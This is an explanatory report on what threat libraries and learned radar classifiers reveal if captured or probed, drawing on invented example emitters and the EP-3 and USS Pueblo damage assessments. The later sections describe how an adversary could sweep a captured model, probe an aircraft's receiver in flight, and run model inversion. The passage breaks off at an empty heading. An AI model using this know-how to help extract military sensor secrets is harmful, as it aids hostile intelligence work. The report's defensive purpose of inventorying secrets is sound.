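# Security risks of learned sensor models: what stored knowledge of enemy signals reveals if captured or probed

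## What a threat library and a learned sensor model store

Armed forces recognise enemy radars, radios and vehicles by comparing what their sensors receive with stored knowledge of that equipment. Much of this knowledge comes from signals intelligence, the interception of communications, radars and other emissions, and gathering it is slow and sometimes dangerous. Some sensors carry the knowledge towards the enemy in a threat library, a table of known emitters (devices that send out radio energy, such as radars, radios and jammers) and their signal parameters. The library is clearly worth stealing, since anyone who can open the file can read it. It is harder to judge whether a learned sensor model is worth stealing. This is a machine-learning model trained on recorded signals or images to recognise their sources, and it stores its knowledge as numbers that mean little to a reader.

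### How a receiver names a radar

A pulsed radar sends out short bursts of radio energy and detects their echoes. An aircraft in the beam can detect the bursts with a radar warning receiver. USAFA ECE's *Electromagnetic Support*, a course reading from the US Air Force Academy, describes what the receiver can measure. A single pulse gives the frequency, the pulse width (how long the pulse lasts), the time and direction of arrival, and the power. Measuring the interval between pulses, which the reading calls the most diagnostic number, requires two pulses. The scan pattern, meaning how often the beam sweeps back across the aircraft, takes longest to measure because the receiver has to wait for the beam to return. The receiver records its measurements of each pulse in a short record called a pulse descriptor word.

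Pulses from many emitters arrive mixed together. A receiver open to all directions and bands may take in up to a million pulses per second, according to the US Navy handbook reproduced in RF Cafe's *Signal Sorting Methods and Direction Finding*. The processor first sorts the pulses into one group per emitter, using measurements that stay steady from pulse to pulse. It then subtracts arrival times within each group to get the interval between pulses, and looks for a matching library entry. Direction and power help with sorting but cannot identify the emitter, so the library can omit them. It must store the signature, the measurable features by which a sensor recognises an object.

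A threat library can need several entries for one radar because the radar's signal changes with its mode. If the interval between pulses drops from 1 millisecond to 0.1 milliseconds while the beam stays on the aircraft, the radar has probably switched from searching to tracking, and the crew needs to know at once.

Here is a very small library. All three emitters are invented, and so are their values.

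| Invented emitter | Role | Frequency (GHz) | Pulse width (µs) | Interval (ms) | Scan | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Long-range search | 2.6–3.4 | 40 | 1.6–2.4 | Every 10 s | Display only |
| Birch | Target acquisition | 2.6–3.4 | 10 | 0.6–1.4 | Every 5 s | Warn the crew |
| Cedar | Missile guidance | 3.6–4.4 | 2 | 0.6–1.4 | Steady beam | Warn and jam |

Suppose the receiver isolates a train of 40-microsecond pulses at 3.2 GHz, spaced 2.1 milliseconds apart, and the beam returns every ten seconds. Only Alder's row matches. If the pulses were 1.55 milliseconds apart, no row would match, and the receiver would report an unknown emitter.

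An enemy engineer would need no special skill to use this table. Alder and Birch share a band, so the receiver cannot tell them apart by frequency and has to rely on pulse width, interval and scan. Cedar sets off the jammer. Cedar also has only one row, so if it has a second operating mode, the library's owner has apparently not found it.

### From interception to mission data file

*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes radar identification as a "memory game". Operators once searched tables of known radars by hand. Those tables later became mission data files, each of which holds the threat library and related settings for one type of platform and one region.

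To build a threat library, analysts use emissions recorded by specialised aircraft, satellites and, increasingly, the receivers on ordinary fighters. They also draw on imagery, open sources and foreign equipment in American hands, according to *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), the Department of the Air Force's manual for this process. Bronk (2025) explains in *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* that analysts have to find the new signal among enormous volumes of familiar ones and, ideally, tie it to a particular weapon at a known place. They write a new library entry or amend an old one only after this.

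American agencies pool the results in a central database. It covers hostile, other foreign military, American military and civilian emitters, because a receiver has to identify every emitter it is likely to pick up. The files made from it can also include friendly systems, as Vedula and colleagues note, so a captured file may expose its owner's forces and allies along with what the owner knows about the enemy.

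Reprogramming centres take what they need from the database, model each emitter in a form that a particular receiver can use, test the result and issue it. Because receivers differ in which parameters they use, the same intelligence ends up in several files, in different forms.

The F-35 fighter depends on such files more than most aircraft do. Around 2018 its developers were dividing the world into 12 regions for its threat library, according to Osborn's *F-35 Combat Missions Now Have Operational "Threat Library"*. Intelligence experts, engineers, testers and data analysts worked together on one recent file, as DVIDS's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* reports. Britain, Australia and Canada run a joint centre for their own files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, which the manufacturer describes in *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*. Ground crew load the file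 from a portable hard drive before a flight, as Shephard's *Australian, UK F-35 Reprogramming Lab opens* (2020) explains. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, puts the number of aircraft delivered by the end of September 2025 at 812. Because copies of mission data files pass through laboratories, networks and drives in several countries, an adversary who wants one need not wait for a crash.

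The Department of the Air Force states that the aircraft's operational flight program, the software that receives and processes signals, contains no threat-specific data. A separate file holds that sensitive data, and its owner can replace or erase the file without changing the program.

Gaps in a threat library can matter as much as its entries. In early 2022, American F-35s patrolling NATO's eastern border did not always identify Russian air defences correctly. Bronk quotes the wing's commander as saying that a jet failed to identify an SA-20 missile system whose position intelligence had already established, potentially because the system was operating in a war reserve mode that the Americans had not seen before. A war reserve mode is a way of operating an emitter that its owner keeps unused in peacetime so that an enemy cannot prepare for it. The F-35s recorded the signal, and Bronk thinks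 it reasonable to assume that allied libraries soon included it. If so, a Russian analyst who saw the new entry would learn that the mode was no longer secret, and Russia could then change it.

### The same job done by a trained classifier

A radar classifier is a model that assigns each signal to one of several classes, and it is trained on recorded signals that each have a label. The public collection in *RadarML* (White, Hosford and Ritchie, 2026) holds about two million radar waveforms, with 1,000 examples of each signal variation on each receiver channel. Some models take raw samples of the wave as input, while others take pulse descriptor words, which describe each pulse in a few numbers. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026) uses five of these numbers (arrival time, frequency, pulse width, direction and amplitude) as input to a network that groups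 pulses by transmitter.

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine its output. They start out more or less random. During training, a program runs a batch of labelled signals through the model, measures how far the output is from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, it stops and saves the weights. The model can then work without the recordings, which can stay where it was trained. When given a new signal, it outputs a score for each class, usually in a form that looks like a probability.

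The three invented emitters show what the weights retain. Let the classifier use only the frequency *f* in GHz and the interval *p* in milliseconds. Suppose that there are equally many recordings of each emitter and that they cluster around 3.0 GHz and 2.0 ms for Alder, 3.0 GHz and 1.0 ms for Birch, and 4.0 GHz and 1.0 ms for Cedar, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on both scales. The simplest classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds a constant:

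score = (weight × *f*) + (weight × *p*) + constant

With enough recordings, training settles on values equivalent to these:

| Class | Weight on *f* | Weight on *p* | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0 | 25 | −37.5 |
| Birch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cedar | 25 | 0 | −87.5 |

The model picks whichever of Alder, Birch and Cedar has the highest score. Alder scores higher than Birch when the interval is longer than 1.5 ms, Cedar scores higher than Birch above 3.5 GHz, and Alder and Cedar tie where *f* = *p* + 2. These borders divide the plane of possible signals into three regions that meet at 3.5 GHz and 1.5 ms. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three.

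The signal at 3.2 GHz and 1.55 ms fell between the library's rows, so the library found no match. The classifier gives it scores of 1.25 for Alder, 0 for Birch and −7.5 for Cedar, which convert to probabilities of 78% for Alder and 22% for Birch. It would also classify a signal at 9 GHz and 0.3 ms as Cedar with near certainty, although none of the recordings were close to those values. Haigh (2026) notes in *Cognitive RF Systems* that a learned model predicts a value for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Designers can add a separate check for unfamiliar signals, but the regions alone do not provide one.

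An enemy engineer could easily work out the borders from these nine numbers and see that the interval separates Alder from Birch. The numbers don't determine the typical values, though. Three quite different emitters, at 2.8 GHz and 2.2 ms, 2.8 GHz and 0.8 ms, and 4.2 GHz and 0.8 ms, would produce exactly the same nine numbers if their measurements scattered a little more widely (a standard deviation of about 0.24). Pulse width, scan and response are missing because this classifier never used them. The library's missing second row for Cedar has no counterpart in the classifier either, because every possible signal lies in some region, whether or not the owner has ever heard it.

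A practical network has thousands or millions of weights, which can hold a lot of detail about the training signals, and some attacks can extract part of it. An adversary may be able to get the class names without such an attack. The weights identify classes only by number, so someone has to keep a list matching each number to an emitter, and that list is often stored with the weights.

An owner can remove Cedar from a library by deleting a row, but removing it cleanly from a network is much harder because the classes share most of the network's weights. The weights might also carry traces of how the collector made the recordings, which a row of frequencies and intervals would not. White, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn in *BladeSEI* that a network may learn quirks of the receiver or the recording session in place of features of the emitter, though they raise this as a problem of accuracy,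 not secrecy.

### White-box and black-box access

How much of this an adversary can recover depends on their access. White-box access means having the model itself, including its weights, for instance from a wreck or a stolen drive. Black-box access means being able only to give the model inputs and observe its outputs or reactions.

An enemy who probes a warning receiver in flight will seldom see its scores, but may well see a jammer switch on. With the invented emitters Alder and Birch, the enemy could transmit at 3.0 GHz and shorten the pulse interval step by step from 2 milliseconds. If the aircraft responds differently to the two emitters, its behaviour changes at about 1.5 milliseconds, revealing the border between them without access to the hardware. The same method reveals the edges of the rows in a threat library.

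### Recognising one transmitter, and other kinds of sensor

Alder, Birch and Cedar are types of radar, and each library row describes every radar of one type. Specific emitter identification recognises individual transmitters by small irregularities in their signals, which come from slight differences in components from unit to unit.

White and colleagues, from University College London, the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested this on 12 software-defined radios of the same model, bought in a single batch to minimise differences between them. Each radio sent the same two types of radar pulse across an echo-free chamber. The team used up to 1,000 pulses of each type per radio, training networks on 80% of them, with noise added at seven levels, and keeping the rest for testing. They saved the weights with a list matching each output to a radio.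 With a strong signal, 25 decibels above the noise, the best network scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At 10 decibels it scored 0.71 on one type of pulse and 0.57 on the other, and when the noise was as strong as the signal, every method came close to guessing.

The test conditions were favourable. The team had set the radios' filters in a way that exaggerated the differences between units, and the networks were trained and tested on a single receiver channel within a single session. The experiment does not show whether they could still identify the radios the next day or through another receiver. But a working model of this kind would be more sensitive than one that recognises only types of transmitter, since each class would imply that somebody has recorded a particular transmitter and can recognise it again.

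Models for images and sonar work similarly. Their inputs are pixels or underwater sound instead of radio pulses, their classes are vehicles or vessels, and training again produces a set of weights. The Department of the Air Force counts both acoustic and radio characteristics as signatures.

### How far machine learning has entered service

Machine learning is furthest along on the ground, where it helps analyse the data that goes into threat libraries but does not replace the libraries themselves. Bronk reports that the Royal Air Force used fairly simple AI tools to analyse large datasets from one of its front-line platforms more than 200 times as fast as before.

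The evidence for learned models on board aircraft comes mostly from tests and small fleets. In 2025 Raytheon flew an AI-enabled radar warning receiver on an F-16, which Army Recognition's *First AI/ML-Powered Radar Warning Receiver for Fourth-Generation Aircraft* describes as the first on a fighter of that generation. Calibre Defence's *Raytheon demonstrates AI-enabled radar warning receiver* notes that the US Air Force is already receiving a different receiver, the ALR-56M, for its F-16s, and that the maker's profile of it mentions no specific AI capabilities. In March 2026 an American fighter wing at Osan, South Korea, added a supplement to the Department of the Air Force manual that lists the ALR-56M among the systems the wing updates through the usual reprogramming process. Germany has gone a step further. In 2023 Helsing and Saab announced that they would provide AI-enabled electronic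 warfare for a small number of its Eurofighters.

Testers are preparing for more AI-enabled electronic warfare. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* lists 38 projects on it in the 2024 fiscal year, covering basics such as threat models, test design and performance measures. The Southwest Research Institute's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* describes models that work directly on the raw waveform as much less developed than those that use pulse descriptor words, and as highly sensitive to changes in hardware and surroundings.

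On this evidence, an enemy who recovers a downed Western aircraft today is more likely to find a threat library than a learned model, though this is shifting towards learned models. Haigh, who has worked on embedded AI for more than 30 years, advises developers to move in small steps from lookup tables to systems that learn during a mission. One design in Haigh's slides trains a deep network beforehand, freezes most of its weights, and retrains only a small final part in flight as new signals arrive. If the aircraft went down, a receiver built that way would hold knowledge gathered on that mission as well as the knowledge loaded before take-off.

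## Working out what the stored knowledge would reveal

Before deciding how well to protect a threat library or a learned sensor model, its owner needs to list the secrets in it, not just the files, because a single entry can reveal several secrets. An enemy who read the library row for Cedar, the invented missile-guidance radar, could learn the known mode and the apparent gap, and could also infer that somebody once had a receiver within range while Cedar was switched on.

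Separating five kinds of secret is useful because an enemy already has some of this information and could hardly get the rest without capturing or probing the model.

| Kind of secret | What a captor could learn |
|---|---|
| Enemy emitters | Which radars and modes the owner can recognise, and how accurately the owner has measured them |
| Gaps | Which radars and modes the owner has missed or is unsure about |
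| Individual units | Which particular ships, vehicles or transmitters the owner can tell apart |
| Collection | Which receivers, places, dates and sources supplied the data |
| Own and allied systems | How friendly radars and weapons look to a receiver, and what the owner's sensor can do |

Any useful library reveals a good deal about enemy emitters. How much it reveals about collection or individual ships depends on what its makers chose to include.

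### What the EP-3 carried

An accident in 2001 is an unusually detailed case for testing this list. On 1 April, a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3E, a US Navy aircraft that intercepts radar and radio signals, over the South China Sea. About half an hour later, the damaged EP-3E landed at a Chinese airfield on Hainan Island with 24 people on board. China held the crew for 11 days, kept the aircraft longer, and returned it in pieces.

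The U.S. Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, set up a team to work out what China could have obtained. The team interviewed the crew, re-enacted their attempts to smash the computers and examined the recovered aircraft. It completed its report, *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, in July 2001. Edward Snowden, the NSA whistleblower, obtained the report in 2013, according to *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), which The Intercept published with the leaked report.

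The radar material on board was electronic intelligence, the branch of signals intelligence that covers radars and similar emissions rather than messages. Four items resembled what a modern sensor might carry. The broadest was a list of radar parameters. According to the U.S. Navy and NSA team, it contained what the United States knew, at the Secret level, about the signals of most known radars, from air traffic control sets to cruise missile seekers. It also covered American and allied radars, including most of those that Taiwan used, but not their wartime reserve modes.

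A collection guide listed the signals operators should look for, including suspected wartime reserve modes of foreign emitters and other modes that analysts understood poorly. Because analysts ask for what they lack, the guide amounted to a list of gaps in American knowledge. A separate database matched precise radar timing measurements to individual Chinese ships and submarines. A worldwide list of fixed radar sites gave each site's name, location and radar type, but no signal parameters.

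The aircraft also revealed a good deal about American signals collection. It carried a device for measuring radar pulses very precisely and a document on how to use it to fingerprint radars. The investigators thought Chinese engineers would learn nothing new from the technology. They were more concerned about what China would learn about American techniques and procedures, which could help it counter them.

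How information was obtained can be a bigger secret than the information itself. Training papers aboard the EP-3 described China's programme for launching ballistic missiles from submarines. The investigators wrote that China probably believed the Americans already knew these details, but probably did not realise that they could get them from intercepted signals. Other papers mentioned a Chinese communications system that was still in development. Chinese officials who read them could conclude that the Americans had a way to learn about equipment before it entered service, and might tighten security at the institutes that designed it.

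All five kinds of secret were therefore on board, and several items held more than one. The parameter list exposed knowledge of both enemy and allied emitters. The site list also exposed gaps in knowledge through its errors and omissions.

### Why gaps and wartime reserve modes are sensitive

A radar's owner knows how the radar works but not whether an enemy can recognise it. This matters most for a wartime reserve mode, because the owner has probably had to test it on the air and cannot be sure that nobody was listening. The owner could find out by checking whether the enemy's signal library contains the mode.

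Suppose that an air-defence force has four reserve modes and thinks there is an even chance that its opponent has recorded each one, independently of the others. If the force picks a mode at random, the opponent will recognise it half the time. If the force has captured the opponent's library, it can pick a mode that the library lacks. The opponent will then recognise the mode only if the library contains all four, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Knowing which modes the opponent has recorded therefore cuts the chance of recognition from 50% to about 6%.

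The entries that are present are useful too. The force could change a mode that its opponent has recorded, or keep using it where it wants the opponent to notice. The U.S. Navy and NSA team similarly warned that the parameter list and the collection guide together could help China plan electronic warfare against the United States, India and Taiwan, and fit its deception to the gaps in American knowledge.

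An entry on a suspected hidden radar mode creates a different risk, because it can alert the radar's owner to a leak. The analysts must have got the idea from somewhere, perhaps a brief test transmission, a document or a person, and an owner who reads the entry can look for the source.

A captor has to be careful when inferring what the owner doesn't know from gaps in a library. An emitter may be missing because the owner has never detected it, because the knowledge is too secret for that file, or because planners did not expect to meet the emitter in that region. The EP-3's parameter list contained nothing classified above Secret. The aircraft's list of radar sites was limited in depth, and investigators judged that China could not use it to determine the full extent of what the United States knew about Chinese radar installations.

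A collection guide removes most of that doubt because it lists what is missing. An EP-3 has a use for such a guide because its job is to fill those gaps, but a fighter or missile does not. The exception is a sensor with instructions to record particular unidentified signals. Those instructions are a short collection guide and belong in the inventory, even if nobody thinks of them as intelligence.

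### How the investigators rated the damage

The U.S. Navy and NSA team used three ratings to describe how well American signals intelligence could recover. "Low" meant little or no damage, recoverable with normal effort. "Medium" meant significant damage, recoverable with concerted effort. "High" meant grave damage that the team considered unrecoverable. The team assumed the worst case throughout, that China would fully exploit everything it had obtained.

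On that scale, the loss of electronic intelligence data rated medium, as did the damage to tactical signals intelligence against China, which mobile platforms such as the EP-3 collect. Damage to the whole American effort against China rated low because the aircraft carried nothing that exposed satellites, clandestine collection or other national sources. By July 2001 the Americans had detected no resulting change in the communications of China or any other country. That is only partly reassuring, because it covers three months and concerns communications, while the parameter list and the ship database concerned radars.

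The team expected little trouble with radars. China was unlikely to make major changes because refitting its aircraft, ships and coastal defences would cost too much. If it only adjusted some signal parameters, analysts could probably recover them all within a few days, working through the emitters one by one. Changes to the ships' radars would also prevent identification only temporarily. A new system of call signs across the Chinese military would be much worse, and analysts could need from several months to a few years to recover it completely.

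These estimates come from an intelligence agency in peacetime, and an air force at war might see them differently. If an enemy changed its radars on the night of an attack, aircrews would fly with out-of-date libraries for the days analysts needed to update them. Anyone using the same scale for a library or model should therefore ask how long recovery would take and what could happen during it.

The assessment contradicts itself on how much radar material China obtained. Its executive summary describes electronic intelligence data as "largely jettisoned", but section 4.3, which covers the subject in detail, concludes that most of the classified documentation had been compromised. The detailed finding is easier to believe because an appendix lists the items left on board.

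The crew threw two of their three electronic intelligence laptops out of a hatch, along with some documents, which may be what the summary refers to. But the third laptop, which held the worldwide list of radar sites, stayed on the aircraft. A disk at an operator's position held another version of that list, as well as the collection guide and the ship database. The printed parameter lists also stayed on board. Throwing out a laptop doesn't protect data that is also on a disk left aboard, so an inventory has to count copies.

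The EP-3 had no adequate inventory of its classified material. Before take-off, the crew left a list with ground staff in Okinawa, but it gave only titles and equipment, not the files on each computer. The investigators learned of some items only when the aircraft came back. Operators had carried papers on Russia, North Korea, India and the Persian Gulf that the mission did not require, and some files had ended up on the hard drives without anyone's knowledge. The investigators recommended keeping an exact copy of all electronic media on the ground for every mission.

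### What North Korea took from USS Pueblo

A larger loss occurred on 23 January 1968, when North Korea captured USS Pueblo, a US Navy intelligence ship. The ship was on its first patrol, and its tasks included intercepting and locating North Korean coastal radars. The crew had 20 to 40 minutes to destroy classified material. They burned some papers in trash cans and tore up others, but managed to throw only one bag overboard.

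The main figures come from NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment USS Pueblo*, a declassified summary that the agency prepared after debriefing the crew. The agency estimated that North Korea had obtained 50% to 80% of the classified documents. The range is wide because nobody knew how much of the torn paper the North Koreans could piece together. Only about 5% of the intercept equipment was beyond repair or use. The ship carried about 397 documents on signals intelligence, fewer than 100 of which concerned North Korea, and about 90 requests for intelligence on Soviet, North Korean and Chinese targets.

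A later account, *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015), also drew on declassified NSA records and agrees on most of this. It reports that perhaps 80% of the documents and 95% of the equipment survived. Its total of more than 500 includes equipment as well as documents, so it need not conflict with the 397. The two accounts differ on the number of intelligence requests, 126 against about 90, and neither explains why.

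Those requests resembled the EP-3's collection guide. They described what the Americans had already achieved against each target and what they still needed. The ship also held the text of about 8,000 messages from a naval intelligence broadcast, much of it about Southeast Asia and China and unrelated to the patrol.

The ship's inventory omitted the items most relevant to a sensor's owner. NSA's *Cryptologic Damage Assessment USS Pueblo* records a list of radar parameters that the ship's operators had compiled and a chart of the North Korean radars they had intercepted. At least eight technicians had brought personal notebooks from earlier postings. The notebooks included flash cards on radar signals, and the agency judged them probably the most damaging of the uninventoried material. A receiver that learns during a mission would build similar knowledge after its owner had completed the inventory.

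The agency also rated the effect of losing each inventoried document. It rated its manual of procedures for collecting electronic intelligence a minimal loss, because the manual did not identify specific techniques or show how well they had worked. But anyone who compared the manual's distribution list with two other documents on the ship could see that the Americans were collecting electronic intelligence around the world. Rating each file in an inventory separately will miss this sort of connection.

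Likewise, each of the ship's receivers was unclassified on its own, but the way technicians had combined them, together with each operator's assigned task, showed which signals interested the Americans. In its summary, NSA described the exposure of its worldwide collection, processing and reporting as "without precedence in U.S. cryptologic history". The loss was much broader than the mostly tactical one on Hainan.

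### How much an enemy gains

People who know these cases disagree about how much such losses matter. Admiral John Hyland, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, wrote in 1969 that an enemy could use the Pueblo material against the United States and ultimately cause "the loss of untold lives" (Mobley). The agency warned in its summary that several countries might make costly changes to their communications security over the next ten years. Intelligence officials cited in DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* said that North Korea did change its communications security after the capture.

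Jason Healey, a former signals intelligence officer who worked with reconnaissance aircraft, was less alarmed about the EP-3. He told The Intercept that most of the intelligence such aircraft collected "would not have been a windfall" for China or Russia. He thought China learned little that it did not already know about what the aircraft were collecting. There is some support for this in the damage assessment. According to the assessment, China had probably already collected most of the information on its potential adversaries' radars, and the likely harm to relations with allies was low.

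The evidence from later behaviour is inconclusive. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence, cautioned in the same article that nobody can judge such a loss a month afterwards. In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the Americans did not grasp the full extent of the EP-3 losses until late 2008, when they picked up signs that China was reading US naval communications. He did not explain why anyone connected those signs with the EP-3, so his report is weak evidence of greater damage.

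Even a visible change may have another cause. As NSA pointed out after the Pueblo's capture, foreign communications change all the time, which makes it extremely difficult to trace any one change to a particular loss. The EP-3 investigators looked back at earlier compromises and found that some of the communications the Americans had been intercepting went silent or moved to other channels, while others did not change at all.

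An enemy already knows its own radars, but captured material may be its only good source on what its opponent knows about them. A Chinese engineer knows the frequency of a Chinese radar, but cannot look up whether the Americans have measured it correctly, whether they have heard the reserve mode, or whether they can tell one destroyer from its sister ship.

The argument is also weaker for other countries' radars. The EP-3's parameter list covered most known radars in the world, and China could have passed on whatever was useful to others. The investigators warned that sharing the material could increase the damage, and named eight countries for American intelligence to watch, including Russia and North Korea.

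The other uncertainty is the cost of changing a radar's signals. The expectation that China would leave its radars largely unchanged rested on the price of refitting them in 2001. A radar that generates its signals in software can change them more cheaply, so an enemy that obtained the same library might now respond more quickly. The Americans replaced most of their cipher keys within 15 hours of the landing on Hainan, but the owner of a captured library has no similar remedy because the enemy already knows what it contained.

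The values in a library are often its least sensitive part when they describe the captor's own equipment. An owner with limited time should first review the gaps in the library, the entries that identify individual units and any traces of how the data was collected, and then consider which friendly systems the captor has not yet been able to measure.

### The inventory of a learned model

An enemy can't read a learned model row by row, but it can start with the class labels. The label "Cedar" would reveal that the owner recognises that type of radar, and "Cedar, second mode" would reveal that the owner can also distinguish its modes. A label with the hull number of a ship that carries Cedar would reveal that the owner can recognise an individual vessel, as the EP-3's ship database did. Replacing the labels with code numbers offers limited protection, because an enemy with its own radars can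 find out which signals produce which number.

An enemy would look for missing classes as it would for missing rows, by comparing the labels with the equipment it has in service. Again, it could not be sure whether the owner had never heard an absent emitter or had left it out on purpose. The labels would not reveal a missing mode, and a simple classifier would still assign that mode's signals to one of the known classes. To find the gap, the enemy would have to feed signals from its own reserve mode into the captured model and see whether the model assigned them to the right radar.

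The owner cannot run that test beforehand, because it needs recordings of a signal the owner has never heard. The inventory can include only the gaps analysts already suspect, so it will always be least complete for gaps, which may be the most important secrets.

The model's confidence in each class is also informative. Developers usually measure how often a model recognises each emitter correctly, and they may set a separate alarm threshold for each class. If these figures are stored with the model, a poor result for Cedar would suggest that the owner had few or bad recordings of it. It could also mean that Cedar closely resembles another radar. The enemy knows both radars, so it would be well placed to tell which explanation is right.

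In a simple model, even the weights can show how many recordings the owner had. With equal numbers of recordings of each emitter, the three-emitter classifier put the border between Birch and Cedar at 3.5 GHz, halfway between their typical frequencies. If the owner had only a tenth as many recordings of Cedar as of each other radar, training would lower Cedar's constant by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, from −87.5 to −89.8. Cedar's weight on frequency would still be 25, so the border would move to 89.8 ÷ 25, or about 3.59 GHz.

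An enemy engineer, who already knows the radars' typical frequencies, would expect a border at 3.5 GHz, find it at 3.59 GHz and work back to the ratio of one to ten. The same weights could also reveal how precisely the sensor's receiver measures frequency. In this classifier, the weight of 25 equals the 1 GHz gap between the two radars divided by the variance of the measurements, so the variance is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2 GHz. If both radars hold a steady frequency, most of that scatter must come from the receiver.

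This calculation works because the classifier is simple. A deep network has no comparable formula, and many developers balance their classes during training, which removes the shift in the border. An owner should still record how many examples each class had, since an imbalance may affect the model in ways that are harder to see.

The input format also reveals other characteristics of the sensor. A model that takes five measurements per pulse shows which five the receiver can make. If the model takes raw samples of the wave, the sampling rate limits the bandwidth the sensor can observe at one time. These details might look harmless on their own, as the Pueblo's receivers did, but become more revealing alongside a list of the emitters the sensor is meant to detect.

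Traces of how the recordings were collected are harder to list, because the owner may not know which quirks of the receiver or the recording session a network has picked up. The owner can at least write down where, when and with what equipment each set of recordings was made, and treat those facts as possibly present in the weights. Classes for friendly emitters need a separate entry that names the ally that supplied the data.

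The inventory should also cover every file stored beside the weights. The U.S. Navy and NSA team found that one laptop on the EP-3 held signal-analysis tools packaged with source code, tutorials and sample signals, some simulated and others real intercepts. The source code contained the names of people who worked in intelligence.

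## What an adversary can read from a captured model

An engineer has to work to extract most of the information in a captured model, unlike in a captured threat library, and may be unable to recover some of it. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a defence contractor and the US Military Academy, names capture as one way a deployed military model could expose its design and weights. This section assumes that the adversary has a working copy of the model, every file stored with it, and as much time as it wants.

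### What the files contain

An adversary can read a captured model's class list and alarm thresholds in minutes. The preprocessing settings take little longer, and they usually reveal the training data's average and standard deviation. Networks train better when all their inputs have a similar scale, so developers usually subtract that average from each measurement and divide by the standard deviation. The sensor has to process every new signal the same way, so both numbers are stored with the model.

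For Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three invented radars, equal numbers of recordings give an average frequency of (3.0 + 3.0 + 4.0) ÷ 3, or 3.33 GHz. If the owner had only a tenth as many recordings of Cedar as of Alder or Birch, the average would be (3.0 + 3.0 + 0.4) ÷ 2.1, or 3.05 GHz. A captor who knows the radars' typical frequencies could therefore estimate Cedar's share of the recordings from the stored average alone, however deep the network is. With dozens of classes, a single average can't determine every share, but it still rules out many possibilities.

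Some developers rescale by the lowest and highest values in the training data instead. Losing these values is worse, because each is an exact measurement from a real recording. If the highest stored frequency is 4.61 GHz and only Cedar operates near there, the captor learns that someone recorded a Cedar at that frequency. The captor may then be able to find in its own logs which radar used it, and when.

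### Running the model without limit

The captor can also test the model on any number of made-up signals without being observed. Suppose a classifier uses four measurements: frequency, pulse width, pulse interval and scan period. Dividing the range of each into 50 steps gives 50⁴, or 6.25 million, combinations. A computer that classifies 10,000 signals a second can test them all in about ten minutes. Recording the class and score for each combination produces a map of what the model recognises.

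The map is coarse at first. If the frequency range is 2 to 12 GHz, each step covers 0.2 GHz. The captor can then run a finer sweep wherever the class changes. Each extra measurement multiplies the time by 50, so a fifth measurement would bring the total to nearly nine hours and a sixth to 18 days, though several computers could share the work.

With the map, the captor can look up its own radars, including their wartime reserve modes, to see which modes the sensor would name correctly and how far an interval would have to shift before the name changed. The map shows less reliably which signals the owner has heard. For example, the three-emitter classifier reports Cedar around 9 GHz without any recordings there, but on the map that area would look the same as the rest of Cedar's region.

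### Why raw samples need a different method

A sweep like this is infeasible for a model that takes 1,024 raw samples of the wave. Even if each sample could have only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 1,024 possible inputs, a number with 309 digits, and nearly all of them would be noise.

The captor can get round this by writing a program that generates realistic pulses from a few settings, such as width and frequency, and sweeping only those settings. This should work well for the captor's own radars, since it knows how to generate their signals, but the sweep will find only the kinds of signal the captor thinks to generate.

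The more general approach uses the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each of the 1,024 samples. Each slope shows how much a class score would rise if that sample rose slightly. A computer that has the weights can calculate all 1,024 slopes in one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as classifying a few signals. The captor nudges every sample in the direction that raises the score, recalculates the slopes and repeats. Somebody without the weights could estimate the slopes by changing one sample at a time, but each round would take more than 1,000 extra tries, which is feasible on a workstation but impractical against an aircraft in flight.

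### Model inversion

Searching for an input that raises one class score is the usual form of model inversion, the use of a model to reconstruct typical or actual examples of its training data. In its simplest version, the captor looks for the input *x* that minimises

−log P(*y* | *x*) + λ × R(*x*)

P(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the chosen class *y*, so the first term falls towards zero as this probability approaches one. R(*x*) is a penalty for implausible inputs, weighted by λ.

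The search includes a penalty because a high score alone does not show that the values are typical of the class. For example, a search for Alder without the penalty might start at 3.0 GHz and 1.5 milliseconds, on the border with Birch, where Alder's probability is 50%. With a step size of 0.01, the first step moves the interval to 1.625 milliseconds and raises the probability to 96%, and the second moves the interval to 1.636 milliseconds and raises the probability to 97%. Further steps add very little, and the score does not identify Alder's typical interval of 2.0 milliseconds. The frequency never changes, because the classifier does not use it to separate Alder from Birch. A search that began at 2.0 GHz would therefore end at 2.0 GHz, 1 GHz away from Alder's true frequency.

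Deep networks hold more detail than this one, but their inversions also depend on what the attacker brings. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the form that recent attacks share:

*w*\* = arg min over *w* of [ −log P(*y* | G(*w*)) + λ × L(*w*) ]

Here G is a generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers *w* into a realistic image. The attacker trains it beforehand on public images. L(*w*) is the penalty for producing an image that looks unlike them. The search adjusts *w* instead of individual pixels, so every candidate image looks more or less like a photograph.

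### What inversion experiments recovered

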